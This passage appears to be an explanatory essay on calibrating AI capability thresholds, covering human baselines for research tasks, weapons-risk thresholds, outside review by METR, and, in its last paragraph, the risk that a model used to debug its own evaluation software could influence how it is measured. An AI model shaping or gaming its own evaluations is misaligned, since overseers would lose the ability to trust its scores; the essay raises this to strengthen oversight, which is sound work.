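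Anthropic's research suite had a fixed procedure and a threshold of 0.6, but its designer set the threshold by judgement. A scale can be calibrated with a known weight, and the simplest equivalent here would be a person's score. Anthropic could give newly hired researchers the same tasks, with the same tools and time limits. If they averaged 0.9, a model's score of 0.613 would be fairly reassuring. If they averaged 0.5, the threshold was too high, and earlier models may have matched the researchers without anyone noticing. This comparison would improve the threshold, but the tasks might still leave out most of a researcher's job.

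The job itself is a closer equivalent to the inspector's weights. Anthropic could give a model and several recruits the same assignments for six months and have managers grade the results without knowing who produced them. The threshold is about doing an entry-level researcher's work, so this trial would check the test against the work it is supposed to indicate. However, METR published evaluations of three successive versions of Mythos between 9 June and 9 November, so a six-month trial would have been too slow to finish before the version it tested was out of date. It could still show how well scores on the short tasks predict performance in the job, and developers could apply that result to later models with some caution.

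No such trial is possible for weapons, because nobody should let a team build one to test a model. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model below this threshold "with some uncertainty". Laboratory trials with harmless organisms, such as the study with 153 participants, can provide an imperfect standard, whose accuracy depends on how closely the harmless work resembles the dangerous work.

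A reviewer must also be independent of the company it reviews. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company when a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits important information. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. By November, Anthropic had the right only to remove non-public information from METR's review.

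Unlike the goods a trade inspector weighs, an AI model can influence how it is measured. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but that finding also relied in part on evaluations.
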